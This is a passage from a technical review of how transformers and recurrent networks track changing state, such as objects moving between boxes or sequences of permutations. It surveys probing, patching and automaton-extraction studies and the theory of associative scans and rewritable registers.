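The r-trivial level seems to match the static texts in which researchers found binding IDs. If Alice lives in France and no later sentence changes this, a model can find the country with one search for the matching ID. Ordering IDs also fit this level, at least up to some maximum, because a count of the people introduced so far never returns to an earlier number.

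This correspondence is an interpretation and not part of the proofs. The theorems describe which problems an idealised network can solve at every input length, but not which procedure a trained model uses. A model could use a method for finding the latest match even when a text contains only one. The theorems also assume a fixed number of variables with a fixed range of values, whereas a text can keep introducing new people. Petty and colleagues leave that case open.

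The box task that Tang and colleagues studied is aperiodic, because every valid "put", "move" or "remove" names an object and determines where it is afterwards. In CodeLlama-13B, the "removed" tag often works more like a flag that can't be reset, since the model tended to leave out objects that had been removed and then put back.

Llama-3.1-70B rarely made this mistake, but that doesn't show it can solve aperiodic problems in general. When an object is removed once and returned once, the model only has to check whether a "put" came after the "remove", which is still an r-trivial problem. The same is true for any fixed number of removals and returns. To test for the general ability, researchers would need texts in which the same object is removed and returned more and more times, well beyond the number of changes in existing tests.

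## When do transformers compute a state step by step?

If a text says "Put the watch into Box 1", a model can look back to find where the watch is. To study how transformers combine changes when they can't look up the answer, researchers train them on sequences made up only of rearrangements. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used rearrangements of three or five objects and represented each rearrangement as one token. For example, the token 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects. After every token, the model has to give the resulting order of all the objects, written in the same way. The token for that order may not appear anywhere in the input, so the model has to compute it.

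The researchers generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements and trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on 90% of them. Some models were pretrained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights. The models learned to give the right order for sequences up to about the training length, but the researchers found no sign that the models worked through the rearrangements one at a time.

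### Composing changes in a tree

A transformer that takes one step per layer soon runs out of layers, because a token can read only what earlier tokens held at the layer below. If the fifth token computes the current order in layer 5, the sixth token can't build on it before layer 6. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes how each update pushes the state into a deeper layer, making it unavailable to shallower layers. Pythia-160M, the model used in most of the experiments, has only 12 layers.

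An associative scan gets round this by combining changes with each other first. Suppose four boxes hold a, b, c and d, and a text makes four swaps:

| Swap | Boxes | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | 0 and 1 | b a c d |
| $a_1$ | 1 and 2 | b c a d |
| $a_2$ | 2 and 3 | b c d a |
| $a_3$ | 0 and 1 | c b d a |

A step-by-step reader goes down the last column. A scan groups the swaps instead:

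$$a_0a_1a_2a_3 = (a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$$

Here $a_0a_1$ means $a_0$ followed by $a_1$. The first pair of swaps turns any order w x y z into x y w z, and the second pair turns any order w x y z into x w z y. A model can work out both rules in a single layer, then combine them in the next layer into one rule that turns a b c d into c b d a. It does this without using b c d a, the order after the third swap. The rule $a_2a_3$ specifies how any order of the boxes would change, and is not itself an order.

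A model that must give the order after every swap can run a scan at every token. In layer $l$, each token combines its own result with the result from $2^{l-1}$ places earlier:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
| After one layer | $a_0$ | $a_0a_1$ | $a_1a_2$ | $a_2a_3$ |
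| After two layers | $a_0$ | $a_0a_1$ | $a_0a_1a_2$ | $a_0a_1a_2a_3$ |

The last row is a running state, because each token holds the combined effect of every rearrangement up to that point. But the third and fourth states are completed in the same layer, and neither is used to compute the other, whereas an automaton would need the third to compute the fourth. A scan takes seven layers for 100 rearrangements.

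Before these experiments, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that logarithmic depth is enough to simulate any finite automaton, by composing inputs in this way. They also found that shallow transformers learned such shortcuts in ordinary training, but the shortcuts often worked poorly on inputs unlike the training data, including longer ones.

### How to recognise a scan

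Li, Guo and Andreas compared four algorithms that a trained model might use. The model could take one step per layer, work out everything in a fixed number of layers (which is possible for three objects), use a scan, or combine a scan with a shortcut based on parity.

Every rearrangement is odd or even, depending on the number of swaps needed to produce it. A model can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd rearrangements, regardless of their sequence. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, and a scan can identify the correct one among the rest.

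Probes should give different results for each algorithm:

| Algorithm | States a probe can read after layer $l$ | Where a probe can read parity |
|---|---|---|
| One step per layer | about the first $l$ | with the state, if at all |
| Everything in a fixed number of layers | all, from a certain layer | at all tokens, from a certain layer |
| Scan | about the first $2^l$ | with the state, if at all |
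| Parity, then scan | about the first $2^l$ | at all tokens, from an early layer |

The researchers also used a kind of interchange intervention called prefix patching. They changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then put back the original activations at the first few tokens in one layer. If this restored the original answer, the last token must still have depended on those tokens.

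In the four-swap example, a change to $a_0$ at first affects only the first token, so restoring that token is enough. After one layer, the last token has not yet received $a_0a_1$ from the second token, so the researchers would have to restore two tokens. After two layers, the last token holds the whole product, and restoring the earlier tokens no longer works. In a longer sequence, the number of tokens they must restore doubles with every layer, whereas it would grow by only one per layer if the model computed one step per layer.

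### What the trained models learned

The models fell into two groups, one matching a plain scan and the other matching parity followed by a scan. Probing and patching always placed a given model in the same group. No model matched the other two algorithms, even with three objects.

Further evidence supports the parity shortcut. In models trained on three objects, a probe at about the second layer gave the right order a probability of one third, as expected if it could read only parity, which narrows the six possible orders to three. Some early attention heads also concentrated on odd rearrangements. The clearest did so at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with 3% for the highest-scoring head in a plain-scan model. In plain-scan models, the strongest attention links formed a rough tree that reached further back with each layer, although some branches were redundant or crossed.

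Li, Guo and Andreas caution that a model using the algorithm must show these signatures, but that another algorithm might produce them too. The experiments are therefore better evidence against one step per layer than for a scan exactly like the one in the table.

Models with a plain scan generally did better on sequences longer than those in training. As sequences grew longer, models with the parity shortcut often began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right. Size had little influence on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two, and the order of the training data alone could determine which one a model learned. Pythia models with ordinary pretraining tended to learn the plain scan, while those without it tended to learn the parity shortcut. First training a pretrained Pythia model to predict parity made it learn the shortcut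 instead.

### Writing the state down

A model that writes out its reasoning can compute a state one step at a time, because each state it writes becomes a new input token at the first layer. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2 to do this. The text lists the inputs $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and the model then writes the states $q_1, \dots, q_n$. It needs only $q_{i-1}$ and $m_i$ to write $q_i$, just like an automaton's transition function.

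Replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from another text showed where this happens. The most important components were the first MLP, at the token $m_i$, and the MLPs in the last few layers, at the token $q_{i-1}$. Attention heads carried information about $m_i$ to $q_{i-1}$, and the late MLPs turned the combination of the two into the next state. The last MLP alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

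The tasks have 60 possible inputs and 60 possible states, which makes 3,600 combinations, 60 of which lead to any given state. Many neurons in the last MLP became active mainly for the combinations leading to one particular state. In this way, 90.0% of that layer's neurons could be assigned to a state, compared with 79.6% in the layer before it and 38.7% in the one before that. The match was perfect for 15.5% of the neurons in the last MLP. Together these neurons work much like a look-up table for $\delta$.

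Zhang and colleagues then compared the sets of active neurons, $N_p$ and $N_{p'}$, for pairs of texts:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_p \cap N_{p'}|}{|N_p \cup N_{p'}|}$$

The overlap was close to 1 when both texts led to the same state and close to 0 when they led to different states. The paper presents this as evidence that the model contains the automaton. But the state is also the next word the model will write, so neurons that only prepare that word would show the same pattern.

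Tests with false states provide stronger evidence. Replacing an older written state with a wrong one hardly affected the model's next state, but replacing the most recent state reduced accuracy to 0.017. An automaton that relied on the written state would score 0, because in these tasks a wrong state followed by the right input always leads to another wrong state.

Training on texts with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896. Probes could then read the true previous state from the model's activations, even though the text gave a false one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieved the true state from activations at an earlier step. If so, the model became more robust by relying less on the state it had written.

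Another experiment randomly omitted some intermediate states from the training texts. Probes on the last token could then read the next three states, with later states becoming readable only in deeper layers. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an automaton running through the layers, but the result covers only three updates and relies on probes. Tang and colleagues looked for the same ordering in box texts and didn't find it.

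The models also had trouble with sequences longer than those in training. After training on up to 20 inputs, a version without position encodings got 99% of sequences completely right at length 20, but 53% at length 23, 9% at length 25 and none at length 30. An LSTM made no errors at any of these lengths. A model that has learned the transition rule should be able to apply it a twenty-fifth time, but the transformer must also find the right input at each step by attending back to the list. This look-up may be what fails, although Zhang and colleagues don't establish the cause.

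### Belief states in small transformers

These models had to output a state after every input. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found something like a running state in small transformers trained only to predict the next token. The training data came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token with each move.

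Nobody who sees only the tokens can be sure of the hidden state. The best possible predictor keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and revises it after each token $x$:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The formula has the same form as an automaton's transition function, with a belief in place of the state.

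When a process has three hidden states, each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle. For one such process, called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues found a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the beliefs, and it reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on inputs they hadn't used to fit it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal disappeared.

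The fractal could reflect only the model's next-token predictions, so the researchers tried a process in which many of the 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched differences in next-token predictions with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The beliefs could be read only from the activations of all layers together, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed register.

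The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the models contain a circuit that updates one belief to get the next. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer arrives at the beliefs for Mess3. They found that attention approximately computes

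$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid Z_s = z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big]$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. The sum starts with the belief one would have without any text, then adds a separate correction for each token, regardless of what the other tokens are. In one of their models, a token's weight fell by about 45% with each step back. The MLP then turned this rough estimate into something close to the true belief.

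A probe can therefore find an accurate running state in a model that never computed that state from the previous one. Adding up separate corrections works for Mess3 partly because old tokens soon stop mattering. It wouldn't work for a long series of swaps, because early swaps matter as much as late ones and each swap's effect on an object depends on the other swaps.

### Why do box texts give a different result?

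In box texts, models mostly search when they reach the question. This includes the box-swap experiments that Oh and Demberg (2026) report in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*. A swap is also a permutation, so the kind of change can't be the whole explanation. The studies differ in several other respects:

| Study | Training | What each change names | Answer required | Main finding |
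|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | general | an object and a box | one box, at the end | search at the question |
| Oh and Demberg | general, with instruction tuning | two boxes | one box, at the end | search redirected by the swap |
| Li, Guo and Andreas | on the task, with or without pretraining | a rearrangement | the whole order, after every change | scan, with or without parity |
| Zhang and colleagues | on the task | a group element | the whole state, in writing, after every change | one step per written state |

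Tang and colleagues suspect the main reason is that their texts name the objects, but they didn't test this by comparing texts with and without names. Oh and Demberg's results suggest that a search doesn't require the operation to name the object, because their swap sentences name only boxes. But a single swap needs no composition. When Dai and Fan tested stories with two swaps, they found signs that Gemma-4-26B had partly combined the swaps before the question.

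Training on the task is another possible reason. Li, Guo and Andreas showed that pretrained models can learn a scan, so ordinary pretraining doesn't prevent it. They leave open whether language models use the same mechanism for situations described in natural language. Tang and colleagues point to research suggesting that pretraining does little to make models learn information that isn't directly relevant to the task at hand. That would explain why a model doesn't track boxes nobody has asked about, but their experiments don't test this explanation. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to train a model on box texts and examine its internals before and after, which none of the studies in the table did.

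*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how state tracking depends on how often a model has to give an answer. It uses Python sessions in which some lines rearrange five variables and print statements reveal part of the current state. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained transformer, on sessions with 64 commands and varied the gap between print statements from one command to four. As the gap grew, the model quickly lost the ability to track swaps, and it didn't learn to track arbitrary rearrangements.

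Frequent print statements help a transformer learn to track a state, but the experiment doesn't show exactly why. They give the model more feedback in training, and they also put more of the current state into the text, which leaves fewer changes to combine. Siems and colleagues measured only the transformer's accuracy, so they can't say whether it switched algorithms.

A version of the recurrent network DeltaNet learned arbitrary rearrangements even with up to eight commands between print statements, while a transformer of the same size failed. Restricting the range of updates in one particular head of the trained DeltaNet sharply reduced its accuracy, but doing the same to any other head made no difference.

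## Can binding and look-up be described as an automaton?

Any system that reads a text in order and always reacts to the same text in the same way can be described as an automaton. The state is the whole text so far, the transition function adds the next sentence to it, and the output function assigns the system's reaction to each state. Such a description is informative only if it limits the number of states or makes a claim about what happens inside the model.

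### The key-value cache as a state

Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, describe transformers in nearly this way. They start from a recurrent network and replace its single hidden vector with a matrix that has one row per token. In a transformer, the key-value cache plays this part, and each new token adds a row to the keys and a row to the values:

$$K_t = \begin{pmatrix} K_{t-1} \\ k_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V_t = \begin{pmatrix} V_{t-1} \\ v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

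A layer's output at token $t$ depends only on this state and the current token, so the equations have the form of a transition function.

Binding and look-up can be described as an automaton whose state is the cache, but that state grows with the text. Oren and colleagues report that the cache for Llama-2-7B takes 0.15 gigabytes at 256 tokens and 2.18 gigabytes at 4,096. A longer story about seven boxes needs a larger cache, even if the final arrangement is no more complicated. Two texts that lead to the same arrangement also leave different caches, because the cache records the history. The automaton for the box world is useful because it discards that history. A register must respond in the same way whenever its state is the same, and the cache does so only because different texts almost never produce the same state.

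Oren and colleagues also tested caches of a fixed size. Once the cache is full, their method at each step drops the token that receives the least attention. With an eighth of the usual 4,096 entries, three models predicted the text of books almost as well as with the full cache. Answering questions about details in research papers required about half of the entries. A cache with a fixed number of entries, each of limited precision, has only finitely many possible values, so a model with such a cache comes close to a finite automaton. But the method only deletes entries, so the ones that remain are unchanged.

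### Attention as a finite machine

Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, define a state that does treat some different histories as the same. For a given query $q$, an attention head can compute its output by going through the tokens from left to right and keeping two running totals:

$$n \leftarrow n + e^{\alpha(q,k)}\,v, \qquad d \leftarrow d + e^{\alpha(q,k)}$$

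Here $\alpha(q,k)$ measures how well the query matches a key. After the last token, $n/d$ is the usual weighted average of the values. If every number has a fixed number of bits, the totals $n$ and $d$ have finitely many possible values, and each new token updates them, so the computation for a single query is a finite automaton.

The query isn't known in advance, so the full state is a finite table with a pair of totals for every possible query. Each token updates the whole table, and the head reads the entry that matches the query. Nowak and colleagues prove that if two texts lead to the same table, the head will give the same outputs after any continuation.

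The head can therefore be described as a finite automaton, but an enormous one. If a query consists of 128 numbers of 16 bits each, the table could need up to $2^{2048}$ entries. A model computes one entry from the cache when the query arrives and never stores the whole table. Similarly, one could list the answers that the reader with the notes would give to every possible question and call the list her state, even though she works out an answer only when asked. The finite description is compatible with query-time retrieval and gives no reason to expect a register.

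The proof also assumes that the model has no position encodings, but the models in the binding experiments have them. With position encodings, the same word is a different input at each place in the text, so it does not correspond to a single transition.

Another assumption is that the head adds its totals strictly from left to right. The order matters because a computer rounds each sum, so a small number added to a large one can disappear. Nowak and colleagues show that a token's contribution can vanish from $d$ and still change $n$. This gives ordinary soft attention more memory than the r-trivial level allows. Li and Cotterell had placed it at that level under different assumptions about the arithmetic. If the layers can be connected freely enough, such transformers reach the whole aperiodic level, but they still can't track whether a count is even, whatever their depth or number of heads.

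### Extracting an automaton from a model's answers

Researchers can also look for the smallest automaton that gives the same answers as a trained model. The standard method is L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. It fills in a table with the model's answers to short sequences. Suppose there is only one box and one watch, and the model says whether the watch is in the box after a series of instructions:

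| Instructions so far | Answer now | After another "put" | After another "remove" | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | out | in | out | 1 |
| put | in | in | out | 2 |
| remove | out | in | out | 1 |
| put, put | in | in | out | 2 |
| put, remove | out | in | out | 1 |

Sequences whose rows contain the same answers count as one state. The table is complete when adding any instruction to a sequence gives a row already in the table, and adding the same instruction to two sequences with identical rows gives identical rows again. Two states are enough in this example.

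The next step is to compare the automaton with the model on longer sequences and add any disagreement to the table. Nobody can try every sequence on a neural network, so the 2017 method for recurrent networks traverses this automaton in parallel with a second one, whose states are regions of the network's hidden vectors. If the two conflict, either the table lacks a case or a region needs dividing.

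In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) applied this method to small one-layer transformers, using the vector just before the output in place of the hidden state. A Moore machine is an automaton with an output for each state. They trained the transformers on seven simple languages of 0s and 1s, with sequences of 32 symbols, and tested them on sequences of 100. They recovered exactly the intended machine in all three training runs for five of the languages, and in two of the three runs for the other two. A successful extraction took less than a second.

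One of these languages was parity, where the state depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The parity transformers made no mistakes for about the first 17 symbols on average, but near the end of the long sequences they did no better than guessing. The method still returned the correct parity machine in two runs, presumably because it had compared the machine with the transformer only on short sequences. So even when an extracted automaton is correct for the task, it may not describe how the model behaves.

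Extraction can also reveal that a model has learned the wrong rule. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on valid sequences of a language that allows nothing but 1s, the transformers didn't learn that a 0 makes a sequence invalid. The extracted machines lacked the state for invalid sequences and matched the transformers' predictions perfectly.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) used a less direct method on BERT, a transformer that processes a whole sequence at once in both directions. They trained a recurrent network to imitate BERT's answers and the vector from which BERT produces them, then extracted an automaton from that network. The table shows some of their results.

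| Language | BERT's accuracy | Agreement between automaton and BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No three 0s in a row | 100% | 100% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, up to four deep | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 69.1% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 99.6% |

The automata matched BERT well on the languages it had learned. The parity result is strange, because the recurrent network that supplied the automaton agreed with BERT on only 49.9% of sequences. BERT may have given nearly every sequence the same answer, which a trivial automaton could match.

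For languages BERT had failed to learn, the automata had around 30 states, although three are enough to test divisibility by 3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BERT had memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. But Adriaensen and Maene point out that L* is sensitive to noise and returns large automata for networks that make errors, so an automaton's size is weak evidence of memorisation.

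Zhang and colleagues call the transitions in their automata a "simulation", because BERT doesn't move from one state to the next as it reads. Adriaensen and Maene see no need for the recurrent network in between, but they describe the transformer similarly. In their account, it computes

$$\hat\delta(q_0,\, x_1 x_2 \dots x_t)$$

which gives the final state for the whole sequence at once. A recurrent network computes $\delta(q_{t-1}, x_t)$ and needs the previous state to do so. The two functions can agree on every state, so extraction alone can't tell a transformer that steps through the states from one that doesn't.

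The method is also limited to small worlds. The running time of L* grows polynomially with the number of states, which rules out the full task with seven boxes.

### How much would a register have to hold?

One reason for a model not to keep a register might be that the state is too large to store. With 100 objects, each in one of seven boxes or nowhere, and no limit on how many fit in a box, the number of possible states is

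$$8^{100} = 2^{300}$$

A register therefore needs 300 bits, three for each object, which is less than 40 bytes. With fewer, two different arrangements would share a record, and the model would answer some question about one of them wrongly. If each box holds at most three objects, 122 bits are enough.

A token's vector in a Llama model with 13 billion parameters has 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 81,920 bits, more than 270 times what the register needs. A network can't use every bit reliably, but lack of space is probably not why the table is missing.

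Space does become a problem when a text can keep introducing new items. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, study a task called index lookup, in which a model reads $N$ symbols and then a position $i$, and has to give the symbol at that position. They prove that a recurrent network whose state consists of $m$ numbers with $p$ bits each can do this only if

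$$m \ge N/p$$

In the proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each have a copy of the network. Alice knows the $N$ symbols, which can be 0s and 1s, and Bob knows only $i$. Alice runs the network on her symbols and sends Bob the resulting state, which takes $mp$ bits. Bob then runs the network on $i$ and reads off the answer.

If $mp$ were smaller than $N$, there would be fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings would produce the same message. If Bob's $i$ is a position where those strings differ, he gives the same answer for both, and it must be wrong for one of them. With 16-bit numbers, a network that can look up any of 80,000 binary symbols needs a state of at least 5,000 numbers, whatever rule it uses to update that state.

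A one-layer transformer can do the same task with a width that grows only with the logarithm of $N$. In the construction by Bhattamishra and colleagues, each position has its own vector. The product of a position's vector with itself is at least 3/4, and with any other position's vector at most 1/4. The number of vectors that can be kept apart in this way grows exponentially with their dimension, so few dimensions are needed. The query is the vector for position $i$ multiplied by a factor $\eta$, and the attention weight on the right token is at least

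$$\frac{e^{3\eta/4}}{e^{3\eta/4} + N e^{\eta/4}}$$

This is at least 3/4 once $\eta$ reaches $2\ln(3N)$, which is about 16 for a thousand symbols. The position vectors work much like binding IDs, since they carry no information about the symbols and only need to be far enough apart.

The comparison leaves out the transformer's cache, which holds a vector for every symbol. Bhattamishra and colleagues reply that researchers usually compare language models with the same number of parameters, and the cache doesn't count as parameters. Either way, the model has to store the information about $N$ symbols. A register of fixed size must eventually fail on a text that keeps introducing people and their countries, so look-up is the better method for such a text. This argument doesn't apply to a fixed set of seven boxes and 100 objects.

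### The three predictions of a register

The first prediction, that a simple probe should find the contents of every box before the question, fails for the box task. Tang and colleagues probed two models and could recover little from the last token beyond the contents of the queried box. This result is evidence only against a table that a linear probe can read at one token, not against other running quantities, such as the count that Dai and Fan transplanted.

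The second prediction was that one edit to the register should change every later answer accordingly. The only single token where researchers have tested this directly is the full stop after a swap. The prediction fails there, because Oh and Demberg's edit affected the answers about just one box.

This test can't rule out a table spread over several tokens. It also doesn't cover the harder half of the prediction, that later changes should build on the edited state. Testing that would require text in which objects move again after the edit.

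The third prediction, that two texts leading to the same state should have the same effect on whatever comes next, fails most clearly. Taking a peach out of Box 1 and putting it into Box 0 leaves the same arrangement as putting it into Box 0 from the start, but CodeLlama-13B often left the peach out of its answer when it had first been in Box 1. Llama-3.1-70B handled this case, but it sometimes left a pill out of one box's contents because another pill had been removed from a different box.

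Tang and colleagues didn't compare these texts with others of the same length that reach the same state without a removal, so some of the errors may have another cause. But erasing the tag on the removed object often brought the missing object back, which text length can't explain.

Small transformers trained on rearrangements fit the first prediction better, since each token comes to hold the complete current order, but they don't compute that order by updating the previous one. Models that write out each state do use one state to compute the next, but each new state is added to the text after the earlier ones and doesn't overwrite them.

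### A network that rewrites its state

Gated DeltaNet, one of the recurrent networks that Petty and colleagues tested, has something much closer to a register. Its state is a matrix $S$ of fixed size, which it updates at every token:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The network computes the key $k_t$, the value $v_t$ and the query $q_t$ from the current token. The number $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old state the network keeps, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly it writes. The output is $o_t$.

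Suppose the key stands for the apple and has length one, the value stands for Box 2, and both $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are 1. Before the update, a query for the apple returned $S_{t-1}^\top k_t$, which stood for Box 0. The first term of the formula removes this old value and the second adds the new one, so that

$$S_t^\top k_t = v_t$$

A query for the apple now returns Box 2, with no trace of Box 0. Queries for objects whose keys are orthogonal to $k_t$ return the same answers as before. A program makes the same kind of update when it writes through a pointer, but an ordinary transformer can't update its cache this way.

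With $\beta_t = 2$, the network can also swap the contents of two boxes without reading them. This time, let the boxes be the keys, with Boxes $i$ and $j$ represented by the directions $e_i$ and $e_j$. If $k_t = (e_i - e_j)/\sqrt2$, $\alpha_t = 1$ and $v_t = 0$, the update becomes

$$S_t = \left(I - (e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top\right) S_{t-1}$$

which exchanges rows $i$ and $j$ of the matrix and leaves the rest alone. Such a network could follow any number of swaps by making one update for each.

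The range of $\beta_t$ affects what a Gated DeltaNet can track. In theory, with $\beta_t$ up to 2, it can solve every problem with finitely many states, even at fixed precision. With $\beta_t$ up to 1, it can solve all the aperiodic problems and some harder ones. Petty and colleagues trained both versions on programs with swaps. The version with $\beta_t$ up to 2 kept working up to about ten times the training length, while the other got worse as soon as programs became longer than those in training.

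A model with a rewritable state doesn't necessarily learn to use it for this purpose, since the pretrained models with Gated DeltaNet layers did no better than chance on programs with swaps.

To find where different networks store associations, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models on sequences such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right continuation is 3. Each sequence in the main experiment had 32 key-value pairs. The researchers replaced the relevant key with another, which made the models fail, and then restored the original activation at one token just before the second layer. The table gives the average probability of the right answer for the largest models.

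| Network | Original sequence | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

In the attention model, the token "3" contains information about its key, C, by the time it reaches the second layer. The same is true of Based, which alternates simplified attention with short convolutions (components that mix each token with the few before it). Restoring the value token has no effect in DeltaNet (the version without the gate $\alpha_t$) or Mamba (a state-space model). The first layer has already placed the answer at the final key, so the pair must have been in that layer's recurrent state.

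The difference between the architectures isn't absolute. Mamba also contains a short convolution, and it couldn't learn the task when the convolution covered only one token. In another task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba without the convolution learned the same two-layer method as attention. The pairs in these sequences never change either, so the results show where the networks keep an association, but not whether they replace it when a later sentence contradicts it.

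### A log with search, or an automaton with registers

For pretrained transformers, an append-only log with a search fits the evidence better than a register. If $e_t$ is the entry the model stores at token $t$, then

$$e_t = f(x_t;\, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1}), \qquad \text{answer} = g(\text{question};\, e_1, \dots, e_T)$$

Without further detail, this is just the growing state that Oren and colleagues describe. The experiments show that entries carry IDs, that the search compares these IDs, and that a removal or a swap adds another entry. With these details, the description yields testable predictions, for instance that the model will confuse items with similar IDs and that a cancelled fact can still affect later answers.

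A database computes its exact current contents by reading its log in order, but a language model's search can apply a removal to the wrong box.

The entries also aren't independent, because $f$ can use everything before each one, as it seemed to do at the last swap in Dai and Fan's stories. If every entry contained the full result of all earlier changes, the search would need only the latest entry, and the log would be a running state. Models can therefore fall anywhere between a log of independent entries and a running state.

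Computer scientists also use automata with registers, which combine a finite set of control states with a fixed number of slots. The machine can store any word in a slot, compare it with another or overwrite it, so it doesn't need a separate state for every combination of words. This makes it suitable for describing binding IDs, which work with any name or country.

An automaton with registers has a fixed number of slots, and a new word written to a slot replaces the old one. Gated DeltaNet resembles this automaton more than a transformer does. On a short text in which nothing changes, registers and retrieval describe a transformer equally well. Once an object moves, the automaton loses the object's old location, whereas a transformer still has the earlier sentence in its cache.
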